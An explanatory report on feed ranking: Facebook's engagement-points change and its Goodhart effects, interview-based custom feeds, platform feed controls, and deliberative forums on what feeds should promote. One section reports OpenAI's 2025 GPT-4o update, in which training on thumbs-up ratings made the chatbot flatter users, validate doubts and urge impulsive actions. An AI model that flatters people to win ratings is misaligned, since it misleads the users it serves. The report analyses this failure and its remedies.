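Facebook's 2018 ranking change shows what can happen when a company turns something people value into points. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg changed his product teams' goal that January from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions".

Facebook employees had just over a month to decide how much each interaction should count, according to internal documents described in Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and studied whether people posted more after receiving extra likes or comments. A like earned one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a comment of reasonable length 30. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 for members of the same group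 and by 0.3 for strangers. Twenty such comments from arguing strangers therefore earned 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points, more than 100 likes from friends would earn.

The surveys had asked about types of interaction, but apparently not about the posts that prompted them. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like in the ranking. Comments between friends may be a good sign of meaningful contact, but a post that provokes strangers into commenting doesn't create such contact. This is a causal Goodhart effect, which publishers then made worse by adapting to the ranking.

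*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed list mocking white people drew 16,000 comments, many of them from critics or people arguing about race. A Polish political party estimated that the change to Facebook's feed ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse.

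Facebook also began to protect its points total. In 2020, employees proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact".

Facebook's spokespeople replied that its ranking had used likes, comments and shares before 2018 and that partisan divisions are older than social media. BuzzFeed and the political parties also had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own choices. Still, the case is fairly direct evidence that publishers adapt to a ranking target. It is only indirect evidence about surveys, because users' answers helped to set the weights but the ranking scored posts on engagement.

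Documented public cases of a survey signal itself decaying are hard to find. Facebook's measure comes closest. Metz reports that it helped increase the number of daily users in 2018, but that by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for it no longer effectively increased sessions. The lack of a survey case is not very reassuring, since Meta's test of the question about returning lasted only 14 days and Kuaishou's tests lasted seven.

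### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable responses. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

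OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared a weakness with the training signal. Some expert testers had said the chatbot's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had reacted positively.

This case is closer to survey-based ranking than Facebook's is, because people were explicitly rating single items. But they volunteered their ratings, whereas platforms can choose at random whom to survey. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so the ratings may have caused only part of the problem. And a chatbot can learn to flatter the person it is writing for, while a feed can only pick posts that already flatter its users, until creators notice and make more of them.

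### What might keep the measure honest

One remedy is to keep some questions out of training and use them only to check the results. If a ranking change improves answers to the trained question by 5% and answers to a separate question by 4%, people probably like the new feed better. If only the trained answers improve, the model has probably learned to raise those answers without making the feed better. The two questions should differ in more than wording, because a flattering video could raise the answers to both "Are you satisfied?" and "Did you like this video?"

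The separate question also becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose what to launch. If a company tests 20 changes that have no effect and picks the one with the best result on that question, that result will average about 1.9 standard errors above zero, nearly large enough to look like a real improvement. Retesting the winner on new users would expose most of these mistakes.

Delayed ratings make a good check because people give them after the mood has passed. OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But fewer people answer later, so a model trained on the ratings is noisier. Creators can also tailor posts to a delayed question, though that would be harder than provoking an immediate reaction.

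*Rotating the wording* would make it harder for creators to coach their viewers and for users to learn which answer has the most effect. It would do little to reduce the model's own errors, since the model would still rely on the same data about users and posts. Because wording changes the answers, the platform would have to run the old and new questions side by side for a while to keep its results comparable. Published accounts of platform surveys do not include a test of this remedy.

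*Capping the survey's weight* limits the damage from any single bad prediction. Meta gives a video with a predicted chance of 0.77 the same boost as one with 0.99. A cap would help with the one badly overrated post in 1,000, but it also limits how far an excellent post can rise. Gao and colleagues found a similar limitation when they penalized a chatbot for moving away from its original behavior. The penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not produce a better true score for the same amount of change, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

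With *outside panels* such as the Neely index, the company can't choose the questions because it doesn't write the survey. These panels are less useful for detecting small changes. A panel that surveyed 2,000 different users of a platform each time could reliably detect a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations between two surveys, but most ranking changes affect broad outcomes by less than that. Surveying the same people each time would make the panel more sensitive.

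Long holdouts can show whether a gain fades, which matters because the benefit of Facebook's points took about a year to disappear. But like other tests on individuals, they miss harm that reaches everyone. When a party in Poland posts more attacks, people in the holdout group see them too. This may be why Facebook's 2018 holdout test found slightly higher satisfaction under the new ranking even as many users complained that their feeds were getting worse. To measure how creators respond, a platform could introduce a survey signal in some countries months before others, then compare what people post and what they say about their feeds.

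## Interviews and written descriptions of the feed a person wants

Survey cards ask about posts a platform has already chosen to show, and the platform also chooses the question. People can instead describe the feed they want in their own words, and a language model can judge how well each post fits the description. Someone trying to give up gambling can write "no gambling", even if they still watch betting clips to the end.

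### From a vague wish to a specification

Popowski and colleagues call people's difficulty in describing the feed they want the "articulation gap", and consider it a main obstacle to custom feeds. Most people think only of topics and keywords, because those are the controls they already know. The study's interviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5, tries to bring out the rest in three stages of ideally two or three questions each:

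1. **Purpose.** The model asks what a post in this feed should do for the person, such as teach them something or help them relax, and how they want to feel.
2. **Topics.** It asks which neighboring subjects belong and which would spoil the feed. One participant wanted news about "my community" and had to say where that was (northeast Ohio).
3. **Qualities.** It asks about tone, depth, and fact versus opinion. A fan of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners chose strictly factual updates over excited ones.

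After each answer, people mark the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. At the end they can add or correct anything, and the model then writes a specification. One participant had first asked, in two sentences, for unbiased, well-sourced news. The specification written after the interview described a calm, factual feed focused on the United States and included a scoring guide from 0 to 1. A summary of verified facts with background and a link scores at least 0.8, a bare headline scores 0.1 or 0.2, and a rumor presented as fact scores 0.

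The system then builds the feed in two steps. It checks every post against a short and deliberately broad list of topics and discards the irrelevant ones. Then it scores each remaining post against the full specification and orders the feed by those scores, without regard to likes, author or date. When Popowski and colleagues combined the two steps, posts on topics that people had ruled out still scored highly because they met the other criteria. The weighted sums in ordinary feeds have the same weakness.

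### The experiment with 400 people

The researchers recruited 400 American users of X from two websites for paid online studies and paid each $11 for about 40 minutes. Everyone first described a feed without help. The researchers then randomly assigned them to the interview or to a second writing task, with instructions that covered the same points as the interview. The system built a feed from each of a person's two descriptions, using up to 20,000 stored posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build and publish feeds. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each feed on a seven-point scale and said which feed they preferred.

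| Preference | Interview against first description | Guided writing against first description |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

The guided writing task separates the effect of being interviewed from the effect of thinking about the feed a second time. Thinking again made little difference by itself, and many people in the writing group said their two feeds were nearly identical. The gap between the writing and interview groups was modest but statistically significant.

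People who were interviewed liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. Guided writing produced no significant improvement.

The interview also made people more critical of their feeds. Both groups wrote their first descriptions under the same conditions, but people who were never interviewed had 1.36 times the odds of rating posts in the first feed higher. They also rated their second feed higher than the interviewed group rated theirs. A platform that compared only the groups' average ratings would conclude that the interview had made feeds worse. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. If so, a few minutes of reflection can change how people judge single posts,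 and their one-tap answers may not match what they would say after some thought.

The experiment compared the interview with people's own writing, not with a platform's usual feed, so it does not show that people would prefer a feed based on an interview to engagement ranking. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favored it because they had worked harder on it.

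### When more detail makes a feed worse

Almost three in ten participants preferred the feed based on the description they had written unaided. Some found the interview-based feed repetitive. Others found it less relevant, including a *Star Wars* fan who got more *Star Wars* posts from the unaided description.

One reason a feed can fail to match what a person asked for in an interview is that too few posts fit the request. Suppose there are 20,000 posts to choose from and one in 200 is about the person's topic, which leaves 100. If the person adds four requirements and each rules out half of the remaining posts, only about six meet them all. The other 14 places in a feed of 20 go to posts that miss at least one requirement, perhaps the one the person cared about most. With a million posts to choose from, more than 300 would qualify.

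The other cause is that a longer description can obscure the main wish. In an earlier study with 102 people, one participant mainly wanted positive posts, but the interview turned to fashion and produced 170 words about it. That person preferred the first feed. Of the interviewed participants, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred their own, which is no real difference, even though they liked more of the individual posts in the interview feed (67% against 60%). Popowski and colleagues then added the importance ratings and told the interviewer to avoid excessive detail. These changes may explain the better result in the larger study, but no experiment has compared the two versions directly.

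The system also scores each post separately, so it cannot follow an instruction about the feed as a whole, such as "half news, half jokes".

### What platforms now offer

Several platforms have introduced written requests since late 2025, though most accept only a topic or a sentence.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a tool called "Your Algorithm", which shows people an AI-written summary of the topics the system infers they like and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. The tool began with Reels in the United States in December 2025 and reached the main feed worldwide, in English, in June 2026. Some recommended posts now carry a label such as "From Running", which people can tap to change the preference. The tool handles only topics. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reported that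 a request for posts from people she follows returned no results. Popowski and colleagues describe posts from friends and family as a common request, which their own system could not meet either.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes the person's feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change in their own feed. Meta launched the tool in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

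YouTube has an experimental "custom feed" on its home page for English-language users in the United States. People type a prompt, such as a request for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work, and get a separate private feed. Each person can have one custom feed at a time, and the prompt expires after 30 days without use.

X has moved more slowly toward free text. In April 2026 it released custom timelines to paying subscribers on iPhones. The company's Grok model selects the posts, but people choose from a list of over 75 topics, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). In June, Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) showed a prototype in which a text box above the timeline held the request "More funny content, less politics".

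Bluesky's version, Attie, comes closest to the research system in how much people can specify. Bluesky's Jay Graber explained on The Liquid Frontier that it is a separate, optional app in which people describe the posts they want and a coding agent (an AI system that writes software) builds the feed. One sample prompt asks for electronic music "from people in my network". The app was open by invitation only when The Next Web (2026) reported on it at the end of March.

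The pages from Instagram, Meta and YouTube give no figures on how many people use these tools or whether they like the results. YouTube says it is monitoring how the custom feed affects views, watch time and revenue, but does not list satisfaction.

### How long a description stays right

Meta's three-day limit and YouTube's 30-day limit suggest that both companies expect requests to become outdated. Some do, such as a request for more basketball during a playoff game. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the three-day limit may change once the team learns how long a request should last.

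Other descriptions may fail because the person learns something from the feed. Popowski and colleagues cite research on design which found that people seldom make a full plan and then follow it, but revise it when they meet something unexpected. Someone who asks for science news may discover only after a week that half of it is about diets. The researchers' system lets people change the specification before they see the feed but not afterwards, whereas Instagram's labels let people object when they see a post they don't want. The researchers also suspect that detailed preferences change more often than broad ones. If so, the specifications that fit best at first would also need revision soonest.

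Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction only in the first sitting and call for a study that follows people over time. The five-week Facebook experiment by Braghieri and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because a single screen prompting people to choose their news sources had a lasting effect. But following a newspaper is a broad choice that remains until someone undoes it, and the newspaper covers new events without the reader having to update anything.

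A longer study could interview people, let them use the resulting feed for a month, and then show them three unlabeled feeds: one based on the original description, one based on a new interview, and the platform's usual feed. If people liked the new interview feed much more than the original one, the descriptions would need regular updates. If they liked both interview feeds less than the usual one, the method itself would be the problem.

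### Ideals and the feeds people use

People may also describe a feed they admire and then not read it. The experiment could not detect this, because participants rated posts minutes after describing their feed and never had to choose between that feed and something more tempting. Still, the published descriptions include everyday interests such as game scores, recipes, jokes and political satire, as well as science and news. Popowski and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that people with full control will ask only for "candy", or will shut out news and opposing views.

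It is also unclear how much of a description comes from the person. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions and sometimes copied and pasted them. The researchers conclude that suggestions help people form preferences as well as express them, and recommend presenting suggestions as provisional. This influence matters more if a platform runs the interview, because the company could suggest the kinds of posts that keep people watching.

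The platforms' tools still rely on behavior to determine what people see in the long run. Hayes said that if people engage a lot with the posts they requested, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. If they ignore those posts, the request lapses after three days. On YouTube, videos watched in the custom feed join the viewing history that shapes the ordinary home page. This protects people from a feed of worthy posts that they asked for once and never open, but it is much less helpful to someone trying to change a habit. In the two-selves model, System 2 writes the description, but whether it has a lasting effect depends on System 1. Similarly, the TikTok test accounts got their old topics back by watching them again.

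A separate feed, like YouTube's, has an advantage here. Choosing which feed to open is more deliberate than continuing to scroll, so it involves System 2 each time. YouTube already has data on how often people return to the custom feed and how often they switch back to the usual one, and comparing the two would give fairly good evidence of whether people meant what they wrote.

### The cost of reading every post

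In the experiment, GPT-5 took up to five minutes to build a feed and spent most of that time discarding irrelevant posts. That is too slow for someone waiting for an app to load, and because people's descriptions differ, it is hard to reuse one person's results for another. Suppose a million people each open an app five times a day, and each time the system gathers 1,500 candidate posts, about as many as X does. Judging every candidate against that person's description would take up to 7.5 billion judgments a day. If the platform received 10 million new posts a day, labeling each one once for everybody would take 10 million.

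*PILOT* (2025), a cheaper feed-building tool, uses a small language model to tag posts by topic and turn a written request into at most eight filters or weights, such as a higher weight for science fiction. The person must accept each one before it takes effect, so they can see how the model interpreted their request and reject mistakes. Ordinary software then ranks the posts. But a short list of rules cannot easily express some wishes, such as one from the interviews for humor that is sharp but never mean.

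Popowski and colleagues suggest using the large model only for the interview, where its knowledge of what people post matters most. The system could discard irrelevant posts by comparing their embeddings with the description's. A smaller model trained on the person's preferences could then score the rest.

### Whether people will bother

Few people use even simple controls, and an interview takes much more effort than pressing "See less". Typing answers to six to nine questions takes several minutes, and the participants who did so were paid. However, they reported less frustration and time pressure than the people who wrote guided descriptions, and about the same mental effort, though some complained that the model replied slowly.

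Social Media Today's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* predicts that most people will never use Instagram's tool, but it has no usage data. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, evidently sees the tool's visibility as a problem, since the company is considering a shortcut from the home screen, prompts between Reels and a conversational version. Giving people a summary of topics to start from should also help, because correcting a list is easier than filling an empty box. But people who edit the summary start from what their engagement data already suggested.

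Low use is less of a problem for written descriptions than for surveys. When few people answer a survey, the platform may apply their views to everyone else, whereas a description changes only its writer's feed. Cunningham and colleagues also report that when people do use controls, their choices agree well with survey answers and quality scores. A tool that 3% of people use could therefore work well for them and do nothing for the others, who may include the people with the least control over their scrolling.

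One careful description, once shared, could serve many people who would never write their own. Popowski and colleagues report that people have published tens of thousands of custom feeds on Bluesky, some with tens of thousands of users. Reposting a "Dear Algo" request works in the same way. But a shared feed can also gather posts from obscure accounts and show them to a hostile crowd. To limit this risk, the researchers propose a privacy setting that would let other people read an account's posts but stop feed-building software from collecting them.

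## Collective and deliberative choices about what feeds should promote

People can describe the feed they want for themselves, but a post also affects people who never see it. Suppose a post spreads a rumor that a small-town clinic is harming its patients. Readers may honestly say the post was worth their time, but a survey of those readers would leave out the nurses who get threats because of it. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* describes a graver version of this problem, in which incidental design choices have profound effects on people when a conflict could turn violent.

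A single user also cannot change what a platform rewards. Someone who asks for fewer political attacks may see fewer, but parties will keep writing them as long as the ranking shows them to everyone else. A group should therefore decide what a feed promotes for everybody.

### Polls on what should spread

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to ask a group what feeds should promote. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports a survey by Rathje and colleagues of 511 Americans who matched the national population on age, gender and race or ethnicity. Participants thought that divisive and negative posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational posts to go viral but thought this was unlikely. Most participants held these views, which were only weakly related to their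 politics or social media use.

That is a lot of agreement for a divided country, but the poll asked about types of content, not actual posts. Almost nobody wants misinformation to spread, yet people can still disagree about whether a particular post on vaccines is misinformation. When the Twitter audit showed people real tweets, they did not ask for fewer attacks on their political opponents.

In January 2018, Facebook asked its users about named publishers, after announcing that the feed would favor news sources that users found trustworthy. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company was not comfortable deciding which sources were trustworthy itself, and that asking outside experts "would likely not solve the objectivity problem", as The Next Web reported. Facebook instead surveyed a random sample of American users, according to Quartz's *Facebook's news trustworthiness survey is two simple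 questions*. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Facebook's News Survey* published the full survey. The first question asked whether people recognized certain websites, and the second asked how much they trusted each one, from "entirely" to "not at all".

Journalists mocked the survey for being so short. In the BBC's *Facebook's news trust survey comprises just two questions*, a Bloomberg reporter likened it to a test of brand awareness. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism saw a risk that it would favor long-established brands, but he thought it would be most powerful when Facebook combined the answers with what it already knew about each person.

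The bigger difficulty was coverage. If one user in 500 recognizes a local newspaper, a survey of 10,000 people produces only 20 ratings of it, and the estimated share who trust it could be off by about 22 percentage points in either direction. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, said that trust was a big signal for publishers with data and no signal at all for the others, according to Nieman Lab (2018).

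Mosseri also explained that "broadly trusted" meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits. Under that rule, a news channel that half the country trusts completely and the other half doesn't trust at all would do worse than one that both halves trust fairly well.

### Averages and agreement across groups

The rule for combining people's answers can determine which post a feed promotes. Suppose 100 people, 60 in one group and 40 in another, say whether a feed should promote each of two posts.

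| | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Share of all 100 | Lower of the two groups | Two shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post X | 90% | 10% | 58% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Post Y | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.30 |

Averaging everyone's answers selects X, because 54 people in the larger group and four in the smaller one approve of it. A rule that rewards agreement across groups selects Y, whether it scores each option by its approval share in the less favorable group or by the product of the two groups' shares.

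Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions, uses a version of the multiplication rule. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's, but cannot reply to them. The software sorts people into groups that vote alike and identifies statements that every group supports. According to *Democratic Innovations* by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, Taiwan has used Polis to involve the public in making policy. Open Rights Group and the think tank Demos used it to collect opinions on political campaigns that use personal data to target people. Statements in favor of stricter rules won the most support.

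The result depends on how the groups are drawn, so a platform that chose its groups by hand could change the result without changing anyone's answers. If the same 100 people are divided by age, and 58% of both young and old approve of X, then X wins under every rule in the table. Facebook grouped people by what they read, and Polis groups them by how they vote, both to find the divisions that matter most on the subject.

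Agreement rules can also rank a post lower because one side dislikes it. For example, 85% of a politician's opponents and 20% of her supporters might want the feed to promote an accurate report that she took bribes. Under the multiplication rule, the report would score 0.17 and rank below a recipe that half of each side wants promoted, which would score 0.25. Yet if the sides are of equal size, the report has more support overall. It is therefore safer to use agreement as one term in a ranking score than as the whole score.

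### How deliberation works

Polls record people's immediate answers, and many people have never thought about how feeds choose posts. In 2019 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, wanted the public's views on online targeting, which includes systems that predict what content will interest people. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* explains that public awareness was too low for an ordinary poll to be enough. Ipsos therefore held discussions with 150 people over two days in seven towns and cities, according to CDEI. The findings informed CDEI's recommendations to the government.

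Most deliberative exercises go through similar steps:

1. **Selection.** The organizers contact people at random, then choose among those who are interested so that the group resembles the population. For a German assembly on disinformation, they called randomly generated phone numbers and drew on a market research database, and filled quotas for region, size of town, gender, age, education and migration background, as Bürgerrat's *Recommendations against disinformation* (2024) describes.
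2. **Briefing.** Participants receive background material that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers usually check it for balance.
3. **Small groups.** At Meta's forums, groups of eight to ten people talk by video. Stanford University's software manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk and steps in when someone is uncivil.
4. **Experts.** The groups agree on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them.
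5. **Decision.** In a citizens' assembly, members write and vote on their own recommendations. In a deliberative poll, they fill in the same questionnaire before and after the event, so organizers can measure how opinions changed.

A deliberative poll also needs a control group that answers both questionnaires without deliberating. Otherwise, a change in opinion caused by a news story that week could be mistaken for an effect of the discussion.

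### Forums on what to make less visible

Meta's first forum dealt directly with ranking. In 2022 the company and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy, held three online assemblies with 257 Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Over three days, participants discussed posts about climate change that might mislead people but contained no false claim that a fact-checker could debunk. They could vote to add labels or otherwise inform users, reduce the spread of such posts, prohibit them or do nothing.

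According to BIT, all three assemblies put informing users first. Participants generally opposed ranking the posts lower because they thought it would reduce discussion of climate change. Rathje and colleagues' poll, in which people said that misinformation should not go viral, would suggest a different result. The posts in the assemblies were not plainly false, and participants may also have been more careful about limiting speech because they had to defend a rule to one another.

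The organizers' accounts differ, however. BIT wrote in an earlier post that the assemblies agreed Meta should take some action "to curb the spread of problematic climate content", which sounds like support for ranking such content lower, the option participants generally opposed. BIT also acknowledges that it did not tell participants how well each option was likely to work, and that some had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones. They may have rejected lower ranking without knowing what it does.

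Meta told BIT that it was applying lessons from the assemblies to several efforts to inform people, such as a tool for attaching trustworthy climate information to comments. These efforts fit the top recommendation, but some continued work Meta was already doing, so it is hard to tell what the assemblies changed.

Meta held a second, much larger forum in December 2022. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll with more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries, who spoke 23 languages, and a control group of similar size. The participants considered 56 proposals about bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual reality worlds. Several dealt with members-only spaces where bullying happens repeatedly.

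| Proposal for such spaces | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Notify people when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Make creators take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the spaces less visible to users | 53% | 63% |
| Stop creators making money from them | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
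| Remove the spaces | 39% | 43% |

Support rose for every proposal in the table, including those that most participants still did not accept. Participants also answered about ten percentage points more of the factual questions correctly afterwards. The order of the proposals stayed the same, except that the two least popular swapped places, so an ordinary poll would have identified the same favorites at much lower cost. Deliberation had more effect on how much support each proposal had, and it lifted one from just under half to a majority. Stanford's announcement does not report how the control group's answers changed, so it does not show how much of the rise was due to the discussions.

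Making a virtual reality space less visible is much the same kind of decision as ranking a post lower in a feed. Meta's example of the forum's influence is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool that it offers to creators of public worlds, although the company had chosen to focus the forum on members-only spaces.

#### Assemblies that asked for laws

Citizens' assemblies have also put demands to governments. The German assembly, Forum against Fakes, had more than 120 members who met for nine days in 2024. According to its report, *Forum against Fakes* (Renkamp, Roch and colleagues, 2024), members wanted a law requiring platforms to program their algorithms not to spread potential disinformation. A "diversity clause" would also require platforms to prevent filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. Platforms would have to publish how their algorithms are structured so that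 any citizen could comment.

In the assembly, 88% approved the package containing these demands. When the organizers put the assembly's measures to an open online vote with about 216,500 participants, only 57% supported publishing the algorithms and programming them to avoid disinformation. A compulsory pause before posting, which 77% of the assembly approved, also had less support online. There, 48% supported a waiting time while software checked the post, and 42% supported a prompt to think again.

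Discussion may have persuaded the members, or they may have liked the proposals because they had written them. The online voters had chosen to take part, and some may have voted more than once because the organizers did not track internet addresses. The online question also left out the diversity clause and combined two demands, so someone who wanted published algorithms but feared censorship could not answer accurately.

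In Canada, 42 people, randomly chosen from more than 600 volunteers, spent over 40 hours on a similar subject. They wanted platforms to disclose exactly how algorithms and advertisers shape what users see, and users to have better ways to filter their own feeds, according to Public Policy Forum's *Recommendations to Strengthen Canada’s Response to the Spread of Disinformation Online* (2022). They made 43 recommendations in all, including a legal duty of care towards users, according to a retrospective in The Tyee (2026).

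### Deliberating with more people at lower cost

Forums are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to run more of them. Nesta, a British innovation charity, tested whether people need to meet in person. Between July and November 2025, it randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on AI in public services, half of them held online. It found no evidence that meeting online changed how people rated the deliberation, how much they enjoyed it, how effective they thought it was or how far their attitudes moved. But with about 140 people in each format, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

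Language models can also do some of a mediator's work. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write statements that a small group could accept. Each member first wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticized the chosen draft, and the model revised it. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups' views often moved closer together.

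Like a survey prediction model, the second model estimates people's answers to a question they have not yet been asked, and it has a similar weakness. The easiest statement for everyone to accept may be a vague one that an engineer could not implement, such as "Feeds should show reliable posts that people find interesting". The experiment covered political questions, not feeds, so it does not show whether people would agree on anything precise enough to rank posts.

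Once a group has chosen its criteria, a language model can apply them to posts. In the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, a model moved down political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility. The researchers chose both the signs and the threshold, but a forum could have done so and might have chosen differently. For example, the four-sign rule doesn't move down a post that openly supports political violence but shows none of the other signs, and many people would probably say that this one sign is enough. Published trials in which a representative group writes the criteria and a live feed applies them are hard to find.

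### Who sets the agenda, and who has to listen

The organizer of a forum decides what it will discuss. Meta says it chooses topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". The weight Facebook gives to comments would probably not meet that standard, although it affects what billions of people see. Meta's forums since 2022 have all been about generative AI and AI agents, and their samples have shrunk from 1,545 people in 2023 to 503 in 2025.

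The organizer also chooses the options. In the climate assemblies, people could vote to rank misleading posts lower, but not to change which kinds of engagement push such posts up. Participants did suggest refinements, such as firmer action when someone claims to be an expert without giving credible details.

The German organizers left more for participants to decide. Almost 198,000 people took part in a first online round that collected 1,611 proposals, and the assembly chose its own priorities from them. But the organizers opened by asking what "we" should do "to protect ourselves and our democracy" from fakes, which assumes a threat. In a later round, nearly a tenth of the comments criticized Germany's political and media system, and some people objected to the definition of disinformation itself because they feared censorship.

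Small groups give imprecise results, but this is a less serious objection than it first appears, because running several assemblies on the same question is a good test of those results. The three climate assemblies reached the same top recommendation. For a single assembly, the uncertainty is large. If the 42 members of the Canadian assembly split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 15 points as an estimate of what the population would think after the same process. The real uncertainty is larger because members influence one another. Even Meta's large forum had only about 200 people per country, so its results are more informative about the world as a whole than about Nigeria or France.

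A more serious problem is that the results are not binding. Before its metaverse forum, Meta promised in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) to publish the results with a response and an explanation of any actions, which leaves the company free to take none. After the forum, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. BIT found that participants' support for more forums depended on Meta acting on what they said. If a company ignores a few forums, people have less reason to take part in later ones.

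Governments can also ignore recommendations, but a recommendation that becomes law binds every platform. The German interior minister accepted the assembly's report in September 2024, and Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations against disinformation* reports that 15 proposals had taken effect by February 2026. Many of the assembly's measures concerned schools and public information, so that count is weak evidence that anyone's feed has changed.

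### From a principle to a score for each post

A company that wants to follow a forum's advice must turn it into numerical rules. For example, it could apply the proposal to make spaces with repeated bullying less visible by defining "repeated" as at least three reports a month. A space with 10,000 visitors and three reports would then lose visibility, while one with 20 visitors and two reports would not, although the smaller space's rate of reports is over 300 times higher. If the company used the rate instead, a single malicious report could make a small space less visible. The participants voted for the principle but did not choose between these rules.

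The German diversity clause is harder still. An engineer could require that four of every 20 posts come from the other political side. If the ranking then picked the four with the highest predicted engagement, many would probably be angry. The feed would satisfy the clause but might make people more hostile to the other side. Another engineer could measure diversity by the number of publishers in a feed, but people could then see ten sources that all agree.

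One remedy is to have the group judge examples as well as principles. After agreeing on a principle, members could rate a few hundred real posts under it, and a model could learn to predict their ratings. A second random sample of people, after the same briefing, could then compare feeds that use the model with feeds that don't. If they disagreed with the first group about most of the posts, the principle was too vague to use. If they agreed about the posts but disliked the feed, the problem would be the model or the weight it received.

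A forum could also decide how much weight a feed gives to users' judgments of posts. Facebook's employees chose how strongly to demote posts that users would call bad for the world, and settled on a milder version after a stronger one reduced visits. A forum could see the results of both versions and say how many visits it would be willing to lose, which users cannot do by answering a survey question about a single post.
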